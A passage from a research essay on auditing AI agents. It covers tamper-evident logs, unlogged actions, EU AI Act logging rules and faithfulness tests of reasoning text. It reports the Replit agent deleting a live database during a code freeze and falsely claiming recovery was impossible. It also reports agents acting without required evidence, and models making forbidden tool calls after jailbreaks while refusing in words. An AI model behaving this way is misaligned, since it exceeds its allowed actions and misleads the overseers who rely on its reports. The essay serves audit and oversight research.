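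Garg and colleagues' algorithm checks the conditions that the log has enough information to decide and returns the rest to be checked later. More information cannot change a result the algorithm has reached. They estimate that it could automatically check every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses on transmitting information in HIPAA (the US health privacy law), and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

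Their logic also allows for events that are missing from the log entirely. An auditor may then be unable to tell whether a rule about every past moment was followed, because an unlogged event could have broken it. A missing event is a more serious problem for agent audits than a missing field, since nothing in the log marks the gap.

### Measurements behind the framework

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. A static scan, which inspects code without running it, reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are evidence of weak security, but only indirect evidence of poor logs. The raw count may also overstate the number of real problems. When they scanned OpenClaw, a personal assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic triage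 classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, though that rate may not hold for the six projects.

To measure the delay that logging adds, they used a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. Zhou's system, which saves a record to disk before it lets a call run, added about 85 milliseconds in a different setup. Both delays are small next to the 1 to 30 seconds that Nian and colleagues give for a typical model response. Delay is therefore a poor reason not to record intercepted calls, but these timings don't cover calls that avoid the interceptor.

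The third set concerns missing logs. The method hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote what. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (word fragments) to the right agent. In a separate test that stripped all agent identifiers, attribution was 22% to 24%, against at most about 4% for other methods. The method can help establish who wrote a passage, but it cannot restore a lost tool call or show that an action complied with a policy. Nian and colleagues have not yet run all five parts of an audit on one deployed system.

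### A claim about every email

Nian and colleagues judge one action at a time, but companies make claims about all of an agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues ask when someone can check such a claim. The two teams overlap, and Zhao also wrote *GRADE*. Zhao and colleagues require four things to be specified in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify these, so nobody can check it against a log.

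For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one of the actions broke the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records include every action, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

Zhao and colleagues use an invented example, for which they ran no agent. In it, a firm says that a person approves every external email from its document agent. They turn this into a claim that an auditor can check, which is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorization server that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes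 out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

Three logs are relevant: one that the agent writes, one in which the authorization server records grants, and one in which the mail gateway records deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

The agent's configuration lets the agent write to any address and includes an approval step, but it contains no emails, so it can't prove or disprove the claim about March. The logs do prove that one email, tx-19, met P-7. The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and attachment match in all three logs. Proving the claim requires the same evidence for every other email that month.

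Another email, tx-23, went to a press address. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no grant for it. The agent's log shows a confirmation under a user's account. That confirmation came from the agent's own chat interface, so it does not show that the server authorized this attachment for this recipient, as P-7 requires. If the server's log is complete, tx-23 contradicts the claim about March, even if the user wanted to send it and however many other emails complied.

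The agent's log lists no grant for tx-31, and the server's log for that hour is lost. We can't decide whether this email complied, since someone may have approved it and only the record was lost. The lost hour also affects the verdict on tx-23. P-7 accepts approvals given well in advance, so if the lost hour came before tx-23, the lost log could have contained the missing grant. The verdict of "contradicted" holds only if no one could have approved tx-23 during the lost hour. Zhao and colleagues state this condition, but it would be easy to overlook in a real audit.

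The agent's signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email through an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor can't decide whether the extra email broke P-7 until another record shows who sent it.

### Why a perfect chain cannot support the claim

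Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log could not have supported the claim, however well the firm protected the log. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its log but never adds false ones. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

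The lemma concerns two worlds that leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

They derive three corollaries from it:

- *Coverage.* Suppose a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". For any world in which the claim is true, there is another with one extra violation that the audited party left out, and the records are the same.
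- *Authorization.* Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, and the independent records do not show this for some action. Again, no sound rule returns "supported", because the same records could exist in a world where nobody approved it.
- *Integrity versus completeness.* Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on the audited party's own entries do not help with coverage. An omitted action changes none of them.

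The last corollary generalises the bottom row of the hash-chain table. In the price-list case, the harness's log cannot support the claim that the agent changed only three rows, because an unlogged fourth change would not alter that log. The database's log could support the claim if it contains every write.

Disproving a claim takes less evidence than proving it. One unapproved email is enough to disprove a claim that every email was approved, provided the grant log is complete. Zhao and colleagues prove this too. As a result, an auditor with patchy records can sometimes show that a firm's claim is false but can rarely show that it is true.

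The proofs are correct and follow almost immediately from the definitions. Their main limitation is the strict definition of "sound", which permits no wrong verdict in any possible world. Professional auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao and colleagues do not address either practice. An auditor who accepts some risk might reasonably endorse a claim on weaker evidence, since the corollaries rule out only certainty and still allow a well-founded judgment that violations are unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also have not tested their method on real or simulated records.

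### Whether the assumptions hold

The tx-23 verdict depends on the assumption that the audited party never invents an action. Few firms would forge evidence against themselves, but a faulty harness might log an action the agent never took. The gateway shows that the email left the firm, while the evidence that the agent sent it is the agent's own log entry. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent tx-23 from the shared account, and the verdict would return to "undecidable".

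Even honest, independent writers can lose information. In Zhou's system, an adapter converts each request into a standard form before hashing it. Zhou gave the Codex adapter two commands, one with the single argument "a b" and one with the separate arguments "a" and "b". The commands print different results, but the adapter joined the arguments with spaces and produced identical records. Hashing or signing those records cannot restore the difference. Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that a real Codex session would produce such inputs.

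A record may also cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a verification service that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the response. In 74 of the 82, the response was exactly as long as the service's limit of about 8 megabytes. A signed hash of such a response is evidence only about its first 8 megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. With such a statement, the price-list auditor would know whether the fetch tool cut off the page before the note about boxes.

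The assumption hardest to meet is that no action can avoid the independent writer. Computer security calls this requirement *complete mediation*, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It holds only if the agent has no other way to act, which in practice means isolating the agent. For example, if the price-list script can open its own connection to an outside mail server, its email will bypass the firm's gateway. A firewall that blocks all other mail connections would prevent this, but the auditor would then need evidence that the firewall was on. Designers can fail to achieve complete mediation even when they aim for it. *Governed MCP* (2026), an operating-system design for controlling agents, first claimed to mediate every path, then withdrew the claim after a count found that only 43 of 59 paths were mediated.

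*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its events in order, so a dropped entry leaves a gap, but an event that never reaches a recorder leaves none. A dishonest recorder could also falsify its own sequence, so the paper recommends comparing records from several organisations.

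The service that receives an agent's request is a natural choice to write an independent record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent and its operator cannot forge these receipts, but the log's operator can withhold some of them. The owner could verify ten receipts without knowing that ten more were missing. An empty log is also ambiguous, because the agent may have done nothing or may have used services that don't issue receipts. The paper reports that no services had adopted the scheme. Receipts would be strong evidence about individual actions, but they would support a claim about all of an agent's actions only if there were further guarantees that none were missing.

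### Three objections

Zhao and colleagues answer the objection that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough by citing their third corollary, which states that such a log cannot show an event it never recorded. This answer is decisive for logs that the audited party writes. A signed log from a gateway that the agent cannot avoid might well be enough, but more because of the gateway's position and independence than because of the signature. Dai and colleagues' experiments on harness logs, which a later section covers, point to the same conclusion.

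Zhao and colleagues argue against requiring a person to approve every action individually. They say that constant requests may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and that an auditor can still check a grant covering a defined batch. P-7 supports the claim about checking. The claim about bias is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and people can approve a batch carelessly too, so they haven't shown that batch approval leads to better decisions. Under either method, the records don't show what the approver understood.

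Zhao and colleagues reject the remaining objection, that the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act is sufficient, because the article requires records without specifying which ones, or whose, would settle a given claim. This reading is fair, though technical standards could fill in some of the detail, and Zhao and colleagues had been unable to read two logging standards that were close to completion. A firm could therefore comply with the article and still be unable to support its claim about approvals, unless it had also chosen the right records and writers.

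## What rules require and what deployed agents record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a high-risk AI system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must record events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

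The article lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Such a system must log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article gives only the three purposes. It does not mention tool calls, their arguments or reasoning text, and it does not require protection against edits or a test for missing events. Providers have to decide which events are relevant, and they could reasonably disagree. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives more concrete guidance, advising firms to log inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes.

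Article 19 requires providers, the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer that receives only a summary of an agent's reasoning can keep only that summary.

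### Which agents the duties reach

No agent has to keep a log under Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these articles without changing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

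Most agents will probably remain outside the duties after those dates. Annex III covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that other AI systems in those sectors are not high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but the price-list agent and a typical coding agent would not. Article 6(3) also exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk, though its provider must document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

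High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling units of the same type and model. Whether a new underlying AI model counts as a significant change will matter a lot for agents, because vendors often replace models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

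For regulated products, the logging rules may come from product law instead of the Act. The European Parliament and Council removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For some other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

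The amended Article 25(4) could help when another company holds the records. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That contract is the natural place to settle who keeps the record of a search run on the model company's servers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

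### What the technical drafts ask for

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The law presumes that a firm meets a requirement if it follows the matching *harmonised standard*, which is one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

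Two of the unfinished documents concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging that, according to ISO's public summary, will provide common requirements and an information model for recording events. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither description specifies whether a log must include reasoning text, a tool call's arguments or evidence that the log is complete.

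Three more specific proposals are circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after at most six months and create no legal duty. The agent-identity draft known as AIMS has the best standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) are individual drafts, which anyone may submit.

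| Draft | Status | Reasoning text | Action arguments | Proof of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Not a minimum field | Not a minimum field | No, though records must be tamper-evident |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft; the May 2026 version expired on 19 November | No record type of its own | The service records the request it received | No, though separate writers allow cross-checks |
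| Sharif | Individual draft; the March 2026 version expired on 29 September | Optional, as a hash | Required, as a hash | No, though a hash chain is compulsory |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | In development | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

AIMS mainly covers authorization, meaning who allowed the agent to do what. Zhao and colleagues report that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a software security organisation, asks for those arguments in its guidance on agents. AIMS also leaves each deployment to define its policies and what counts as complying with them.

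Sharif's format has a record type for each kind of event, including tool calls, tool responses and decisions. A tool-call record must contain the tool's name and a hash of the parameters, and a tool-response record must contain a hash of the response. A decision record must contain the type of decision and may also contain a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score, the number of alternatives the agent considered, and the policy that governed the choice. Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of the log.

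A hash is useful only if someone has kept the original. If the company saved a copy of the supplier's page and the copy's hash matches the one in the log, the auditor knows exactly what text the fetch tool returned, including whether the note about boxes was there. Without the copy, the auditor can't learn any of this from the hash. The same applies to the script, and even more to the reasoning, since the deployer often never has the original.

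The draft partly addresses gaps in the log. If a crash prevents the agent from writing a record, the agent must insert an error record when it resumes. This documents a gap the agent detects, but not a call that bypassed the logger. The draft also recommends, but does not require, a closing record for each session. If a log stops early, the agent may have crashed, someone may have deleted records, or the implementation may not write closing records.

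Sharif's draft presents the format as a direct answer to Article 12 but misdescribes the law. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to follow recognised standards or common specifications, but the adopted article contains no such requirement. The draft's August 2026 start date is also outdated. A company should not treat the draft's mapping to the Act as legal advice.

The architecture draft comes closest to what an auditor needs, because Kuehlewind and Birkholz divide the writing among the user's system, the agent and the outside services. They propose four types of record:

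- *Interaction records* hold prompts, model responses, approvals and refusals.
- *Action records* hold events at the boundary where an action took effect.
- *Delegation records* show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- *Authorization transition records* show how permissions changed during the run.

A shared identifier links the four, so an auditor can trace a user's request through to its effect. The service logs the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. In the price-list case, the database would record the three writes it received, including 18.00 and 9.50.

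The benefit shrinks when a tool runs on the same machine as the agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz count the shell and the file system as tools that should write their own records, but whoever controls the machine may control those records too. They accept that one company may fill several roles, and note the risk that the recorder will collude with the agent's operator. They propose using an independent recorder or registering the records in an outside log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Like a checkpoint on a hash chain, registration doesn't help with events that nobody recorded.

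### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

Many companies already have a log format for their agents, chosen for operational reasons. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for monitoring data so that one vendor's tools can read another's records. Its documentation still marked its conventions for generative AI as in development at the end of 2025.

In those conventions, each model call or tool run produces a *span*, a timed record of one operation. The standard fields include the type of operation, the model and its provider, the number of tokens, any error, and the name and identifier of a tool call. The operator must turn on recording for prompts, system instructions, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results. The documentation gives sensitive data and size as reasons for leaving this content out, and suggests that operators who want it can store it separately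 and put a reference in the span.

With the defaults, the price-list run would leave a timeline of three model calls, a fetch and a script. An engineer could see which step was slow or crashed, but the log would not contain the page or the script, so an auditor couldn't tell from it how the wrong price got into the database. Operators can also choose to sample, keeping only a fraction of traces to save money. This is sensible for measuring speed, but a sampled log cannot support a claim about every action. Conventions describe what software should emit, and a later section examines what sixteen frameworks actually save.

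### Who the traces are for

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what the public can learn about agents' records and controls. They collected 63 public documents from 2020 onward: 46 research papers and 17 others, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder read each document and judged whether it showed each function clearly, showed it partially, or left it unclear or absent. The table gives the number of documents that clearly showed each function.

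| Function | All 63 | Research papers (46) | Other documents (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 28 | 9 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only one document described a clear route for challenges, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a running agent. Many others mentioned such measures vaguely. For example, 38 of the 63 partially described a way to undo or repair an action, often a retry or a snapshot that could restore a file but not recall an email.

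Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve debugging first and do less for people who want an answer. They write that a tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorized the recipient or who can retract the message. For example, a customer might receive a quote that lists brackets at ten times the right price. The company may have an excellent trace, but the customer does not know that an agent set the price and has no reference number to use when asking about it.

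I trust the general pattern more than the exact counts. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to inspect, which favours traces, and there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper about a benchmark. The other documents show the same imbalance, but there are only 17. No second coder checked the judgments. An automated text search found words about tools and traces (mean hit rate 0.49) far more often than words about checkpoints, repair and appeals (0.11), but this mainly confirms a difference in vocabulary. The coding covered whether traces were visible, not their purpose, so the claim about debugging rests on the researchers' reading of the documents. The researchers state that companies may have controls they don't publish.

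### The Replit database deletion

An incident from July 2025 shows why an agent's own account needs an outside check. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a programming platform. According to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and apologised.

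A faithful transcript of that session would contain the agent's statement that recovery was impossible. The restored database showed that this was false because its contents did not depend on what the agent said about rollbacks.

The reason the agent ran the command is much less certain. The agent said it had panicked, and news reports repeated this widely, but the agent had also made the false statement about recovery. The public evidence, mostly Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, establishes the deletion and the successful rollback fairly well, but it is a poor basis for explaining the cause.

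### The case for recording less

One reason not to log everything after an incident like this is that a full trace can contain many secrets. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that sensitive data can appear in the intermediate messages of personal agents even when nobody intended the user to see it. These agents also need access to keys, account credentials and local files. If a tool prints a password and the harness saves the output, the password is also in the log, where more people may be able to read it.

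The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so a duty to log does not entitle a company to store everything that passes through an agent. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, will collect names, addresses and complaints from people who never chose to use it.

An agent's log also shows what employees asked the agent to do, when they asked, and how often they overruled it. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise worries about surveillance and provoke resistance. Workers who expect their manager to read the log may phrase requests more carefully or take awkward ones elsewhere, which would leave the record less complete. Only 9 of the 63 documents in Shi and DiFranzo's own study clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

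They propose keeping one record of each action and giving different people different views of it. A developer could see the detailed steps, an auditor the permissions and policy versions, and an affected customer only the action that concerned them, all under the same identifier. This seems right for access, but it doesn't settle how much to store, because somebody still has to hold the underlying record.

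Sharif's hashes reduce what the log holds but protect some data poorly. Anyone can hash a guess at the original and compare the two hashes, so the hash of a short, predictable value, such as an employee's email address on its own, is easy to reverse. For deletion requests, the draft has *tombstones*, records that replace deleted content while preserving the chain. An auditor who finds one at least knows that an entry existed and that someone removed its content.

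Deleting an entry from the main log may not erase the information in it, because agents copy information into memories and summaries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it. The paper surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and it includes audit records in that information. The surveyed research focused more on storing and retrieving the information than on governing or discarding it.

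The context is the hardest item to decide on because it holds most of the incidental personal data, but an auditor needs it to know whether the note about boxes ever reached the model. Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping records for a limited time that depends on the type of action, and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. That would work for the price list if the sales team noticed the wrong quotes within a few weeks. If a customer discovered the overcharge in the seventh month, the company might already have deleted the trace, even if it had voluntarily followed the AI Act's six-month minimum.

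## Experiments on whether written reasoning explains actions

The model's provider decides how much reasoning to release, so the price-list company could keep every record it receives and still lack the text most likely to explain the wrong prices. If the company does have that text, the auditor has to decide how much to trust it. Researchers test how well written reasoning explains a model's actions by changing the information the model receives and checking whether its actions and its written reasoning also change.

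### What survives for the auditor

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a company that runs one on its own machines can save all of its reasoning text. A customer of a closed model gets only what the provider sends, which from Anthropic is at most a summary. Of the six models Cartagena and Teixeira tested in *Mind the GAP* (2026), only DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed any reasoning to search.

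When Codex shortens a conversation, it keeps an encrypted block. An auditor who finds the block can tell that it carried something forward, but only the provider can say what. Because of the shortening, a passage in the saved log may also have been missing from the model's context when it took a later action.

A summary can leave out the one sentence about boxes even if the reasoning contained it. The provider's terms determine how long it keeps the raw text, if it stored it at all, so a company that wants help with an investigation should ask early.

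### Planting and removing information

Reasoning text is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the model's action. Nobody can settle that by reading the text, so researchers compare runs:

1. They run the same task many times with a piece of information in the context and many times without it.
2. They check whether the action differs between the two sets.
3. In the runs that contained the information, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

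If removing a piece of information changes an agent's action, but the agent never mentions that information in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause. Agents also sometimes discuss information at length even though removing it doesn't change what they do.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that combines the three steps. A *monitor*, usually a second model, reads the first model's reasoning and flags cases where the planted information seems to have caused the answer. The score gives credit in proportion to the cases where the information actually caused the answer.

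Suppose the price-list company reruns its task 100 times with the standing instruction and 100 times without it. The per-box prices end up in the database in 80 of the runs with the instruction and 20 of the runs without it. In 30 of the 80, the reasoning cites the instruction, and a monitor flags those 30.

```
effect of the instruction   = 0.80 − 0.20  = 0.60
share of errors it caused   = 0.60 ÷ 0.80  = 0.75   (at least)
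share of errors flagged     = 30 ÷ 80      = 0.375
score                       = 0.375 ÷ 0.75 = 0.50
```

The instruction accounts for at least 60 of the 80 errors, and the reasoning mentions it about half as often as it should. But which errors the instruction caused can't be determined from these totals. Some of the 30 mentions may come from runs that would have gone wrong without the instruction, and the score would be the same. A company that wants to explain a particular run can learn only how likely each explanation is.

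Not all researchers use "faithful" in this way. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning step as faithful if the evidence available to the agent supports it. "The page lists the bracket at 18.00" would pass that test whatever the model then did with the figure.

### From worked examples to hints

The method predates today's agents. As Cartagena and Teixeira recount, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent why the models chose their answers. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

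Those models are now several generations old, and they wrote out reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on models trained to reason before they answer. They asked questions with and without a hint at the answer and looked at the cases where the model used the hint. The share of those cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%.

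METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued later that year that such hints are too easy, because a model can copy the answer without working anything out and so has no need to write about the hint. When METR used hints that took several steps of reasoning to exploit, the models almost always wrote those steps down.

If METR is right, reasoning text is more useful to an auditor when the task requires more writing. That would make it less useful for the price-list auditor, since a model hardly needs to write anything to choose between 18.00 and 1.80.

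### Withholding evidence from agents

Hint studies mostly use exam questions. An agent's trace also shows what it looked up before it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to assume that the agent acted on what it found.

The researchers wrote 656 cases in areas such as refunds, legal operations and smart-home control. They tested five models on them (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4), running each in its own family's harness and in a shared one based on ReAct, for a total of ten configurations. A program with fixed rules checked whether the agent had established the necessary facts before each action that had an external effect. For example, an agent that refunds charge C2 must have read the amount of C2, and reading the same amount from charge C1 does not count. The program did not use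 hidden reasoning.

Success rates ranged from 38% to 67%. The models were much better at judging actions that someone else proposed, with most configurations scoring above 90%. In cases that called for a single action, the agents made 37% to 67% of their attempts before they had all the required evidence. Once they had it, nine of the ten configurations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

Lin and colleagues then changed the evidence in 43 of the single-action cases, using three of the configurations. In one version, they made a record decisive for the action unavailable. In another, which they could build for 22 of the cases, a field in the record contradicted the action.

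| Configuration | Acted although the record was missing | After seeing the relevant tool responses together | After the requester vouched for the missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM | 20 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Qwen | 23 of 43 | 13 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Withholding the record made action less likely by 37 to 45 percentage points, and contradicting it made action less likely by 55 to 70. The evidence therefore mattered on average, but the agents still acted about half the time when the record was withheld. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they did so, the trace contains a call to the tool that should have supplied the record, though the agent may not have noticed that the record was missing before it acted. A reviewer who skimmed such a trace would see a query followed by an action, and would probably think the agent had been careful.

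The last two columns of the table show tests of what would stop the agents. Gathering the relevant tool responses in one place helped somewhat, but only Qwen's drop was clearly larger than chance. Having the requester say that someone had already checked the missing record and found it fine helped much more, though most people would have guessed that this reassurance would encourage the agents to go ahead. An auditor who judges by intuition which sentence in a context influenced the model could easily make the same mistake.

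The harness also affects outcomes. Qwen's outcomes differed between its two harnesses in 134 of 570 cases, where a case counted as a success if at least two of three attempts succeeded. An auditor who reruns a task therefore needs the original harness as well as the original model.

*From Evidence to Action* notes that the trace and the context show what information was available and what the agent did, but "neither establishes what the model internally relied on." The interventions come closer to establishing this, but they measure a tendency across many cases.

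### Evidence that agents mention and do not use

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that analyse biological data. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells and renaming identifiers, changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. Answers agreed 98% of the time in both cases, so larger differences should reflect changes in the evidence.

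When the researchers removed the evidence behind the expected answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents registered that the evidence was missing but did not act on it. When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of runs gave the answer it now supported and 30% gave the old one.

An agent may mention a fact in its reasoning without that fact affecting what it does. If the price-list reasoning includes the words "brackets are per box of ten", the agent noticed the note, but the note may not have changed its action. The biology agents also noticed facts that did not change their answers.

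*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS on tasks in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also analysed the traces, labelling each step as a hypothesis, a piece of evidence, a test, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and then linking steps that depended on each other.

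In 68% of the traces, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%).

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored at least some evidence, not the share of all evidence ignored. A model labelled what the agents wrote, so the labelling could miss a result that influenced the next tool call without any comment from the agent. I think the figure is strong evidence that these agents rarely wrote down what their results meant, but weaker evidence that the results had no effect. Two of the three models were already old when the study appeared.

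### Changing only the source of a statement

An agent's context mixes the user's request with web pages, old notes and other people's text. The agent may choose the right action while relying partly on material it should have ignored. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using 450 tasks, each with one correct next action and eight removable pieces of context.

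The main experiment adds one sentence to the agent's context and varies the label that describes the sentence's source. In one task, the correct action is to exchange some items, and the added sentence is an instruction to cancel the order instead. One version labels the source as trusted and current, and the other labels it as untrusted and external. Everything else stays the same, so any consistent difference in the agent's action must come from the label.

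Across five open-weight models, the action differed between the two versions in 5.4% of cases where the sentence competed with the correct action and in 1.7% of cases where it supported the correct action. In the competing cases, the untrusted label changed 4.0% of actions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The models do respond to what the context says about sources, but to different degrees. The gap between the competing and supporting cases was 0.2 percentage points for one model and 8.7 for another.

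A second experiment matters more to an auditor. Liao and colleagues describe a task in which the current user authorises two bags, but an outdated preference is for four. A small Qwen model entered two when given the full context, four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two again when the outdated preference was also removed. The correct answer in the first run had hidden the preference's potential influence. This exact pattern appeared in 2.4% of the comparisons.

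The researchers measured these rates on tasks they designed to contain conflicts, and a written label is only a stand-in for the real channel through which a document arrives. They also removed all the unauthorised material at once, so the 2.4% does not show which item was responsible in each case.

The example of the bags shows a weakness in removing one input at a time. Suppose the price-list company deletes its standing instruction and the wrong prices keep appearing. The instruction may have had no effect, or something else, such as the layout of the supplier's table, may have been enough on its own to make the model write 18.00. To tell which, the company would have to vary both, separately and together. Eight pieces of context give 256 combinations of keeping or removing each, and a long agent run has far more than eight pieces.

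An agent's task sometimes influences its actions less than one would expect. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the task halfway through a recorded run, so that the next recorded action no longer fits, then samples five responses and counts how many keep the old action. The share grew as the models received more training on example runs. Such an agent may act from habit, so a fluent explanation of how the action serves the user's goal could be wrong about the cause even if the action is right.

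### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which an agent's text contradicted its tool calls. They gave six models requests for data the agent should not access, in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Most of the requests included a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to break its rules. The tools were mock-ups with planted personal data. The researchers used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls and pattern matching to identify refusals in the final messages.

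All six models sometimes tried the forbidden call and then refused in the final message. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. It was most common in GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use, where 211 of 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. Under the same prompt, 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals did.

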